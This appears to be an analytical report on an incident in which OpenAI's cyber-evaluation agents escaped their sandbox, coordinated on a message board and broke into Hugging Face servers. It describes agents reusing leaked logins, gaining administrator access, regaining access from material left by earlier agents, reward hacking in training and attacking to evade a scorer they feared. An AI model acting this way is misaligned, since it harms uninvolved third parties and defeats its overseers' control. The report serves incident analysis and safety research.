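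OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July and soon had tens of thousands of agents running, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 of the agents joined the new board. If there were 40,000 agents, that is 3%. At that rate, a closely watched trial of 100 agents would have had a 95% chance of including at least one that joined. A small trial might have produced less of the behaviour, since many agents joined because others were already there, but it would have been an easy precaution.

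### The intrusion and its discovery

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July agents took private information from one of the company's servers, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator access to several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

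Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI wrote to the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to a different attack, in which agents had taken over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some of those agents ran on another internal model and had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. On 20 July, staff found stolen Hugging Face logins and realised that the two companies were probably dealing with the same incident.

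OpenAI's report describes no effect on its customers' data. The harm fell mainly on Hugging Face, which had no part in the evaluation.

### Why the agents kept looking

Most of the tasks that brought agents to the message board may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

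Some of the 198 could simply be very hard. But ExploitGym's creators, whom Wijk and colleagues cite, estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. If they are right, models must have found the correct answers for some of these targets in other ways.

The agents rarely gave up. The longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and end up on the board. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack to be persistent and to collaborate, because those qualities help on long, difficult jobs. An agent like this can make many attempts in a single run, so one failure is even weaker evidence that it will stop than it would be for most people.

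An impossible task can lead an agent to look for a way round the rules. The agent treats another company's servers as an acceptable way partly because training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. It got into the place where OpenAI had stored the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, though the site offered no way to set one. It took control of its machine to make the change and was also rewarded.

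OpenAI's later review found that cheating and unauthorised probing became more common during training runs that produced the model. In one run, unauthorised messages between agents did not become much more frequent overall, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. These findings come from OpenAI's own reading of its models' reasoning, after it knew what to look for.

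The evidence suggests a disposition that faults in training had strengthened. It also appeared outside Artifactory. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that researchers later found about 18,000 messages that OpenAI's agents had exchanged on an obscure German wiki from May onwards. But the disposition depended heavily on circumstances. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents attacked infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when given the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products.

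### What METR and Redwood Research found

Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, although their written reasoning showed they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical.

OpenAI said the agents wanted to find the solutions to ExploitGym tasks online. Wijk and colleagues instead found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task, but they thought the scorer would read their records and disqualify them for getting the answer in the wrong way.

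OpenAI was running no such check. The agents could have submitted their answers and got full marks, so they attacked a company because of a misunderstanding. The attack also failed in its purpose, because they found nothing there that solved their problem. Anyone who had judged the danger by how well the agents understood their own test would have greatly underestimated it.

The investigation was limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and all but one of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed came from after the 6 July rebuild. They could not run the main model. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, to help review the material, and they caught those agents making mistakes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that they had disclosed any removals important to their conclusions.

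The investigation's agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did in July, but not of what staff thought in May and June.

### An outlier, a failed response or a warning

OpenAI called the incident an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. The timeline does not fit this description well, because all three had occurred together by 26 May, when agents stuck on their tasks used tips from the board to get online, and did so again in June and July. The description is more convincing for OpenAI's public products, where agents have stricter instructions and other safeguards, but the attack on Hugging Face came from a test environment that had neither.

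Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, also objected to talk of rogue agents, but on different grounds. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she blamed faulty reward functions, the rules that decide what a model gets credit for, on a task that people had given it. Her comments came in July, before OpenAI published the examples from training, which largely support her view. But her explanation, like Melanie Mitchell's similar one, gives no reason to expect the behaviour to stop.

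The case for a failure of incident response is stronger. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Constantin (2026) went further than OpenAI by referring to prevention in the headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Whether an earlier response would have prevented the breach depends on what OpenAI did. When it repaired Artifactory in July, agents got out again within two days, so the same repair in May might only have sent them looking for another route sooner. Stopping the evaluations, or monitoring the agents' reasoning while they ran, would have had a better chance of preventing the breach.

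When OpenAI later replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring system, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Catching an attack is easier after studying it, but the system also flagged a new escape within 15 minutes during training in September.

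OpenAI had received more general warnings too. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that David Robinson, who left OpenAI after more than three years, said the company fixes safety problems only once they emerge. The July repair fits his description, since it dealt with the outage and the known flaw but not with the agents' tendency to look for other flaws.

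Of the three outside investigators, Ajeya Cotra drew the most alarming conclusion. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately to steal answers, and was surprised by how many there were and how willingly they risked their own tasks to help the group. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she called the incident a major warning, possibly the last. It felt to her "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover, though she stressed that this was her personal view.

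Few people outside OpenAI have seen as much of the evidence as Cotra, and her surprise is informative because she studies how AI systems might escape human control. But nobody can measure how close AI systems are to a takeover, and the agents in July were trying to pass a test, so her percentage is best understood as a judgement of how serious the incident was. Her forecast that there may never be a clearer warning depends on how fast agents improve and whether developers change their methods, neither of which can be determined from one incident.

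### What nobody has established about the decisions

There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI judged the agents harmless because they were clumsy. Nobody appears to have noticed the failed attempt of 8 May, let alone dismissed it. By 27 June, the responders were looking at agents that had managed to communicate and to reach other systems through Artifactory. The three failed attempts of 6 July might have reassured someone, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone looked at them before evaluations resumed.

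OpenAI has also not explained why the on-call staff advised against stopping the run. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The staff may have thought that hacking was normal in a hacking test, or that the network would contain it. They may have felt the schedule pressure that the executives had described. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which suggests that staff may not have known who should handle it.

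Complacency after a near miss is another possibility, since the agents had been getting out for a month without any harm that anyone noticed. The experiments on near misses make that plausible, but they can't show what these people were thinking.

OpenAI's new procedure expects staff to pause any activity that triggers a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the June alert had counted as severe, the responders would have had to pause the evaluation, because they had already confirmed that the activity was real.
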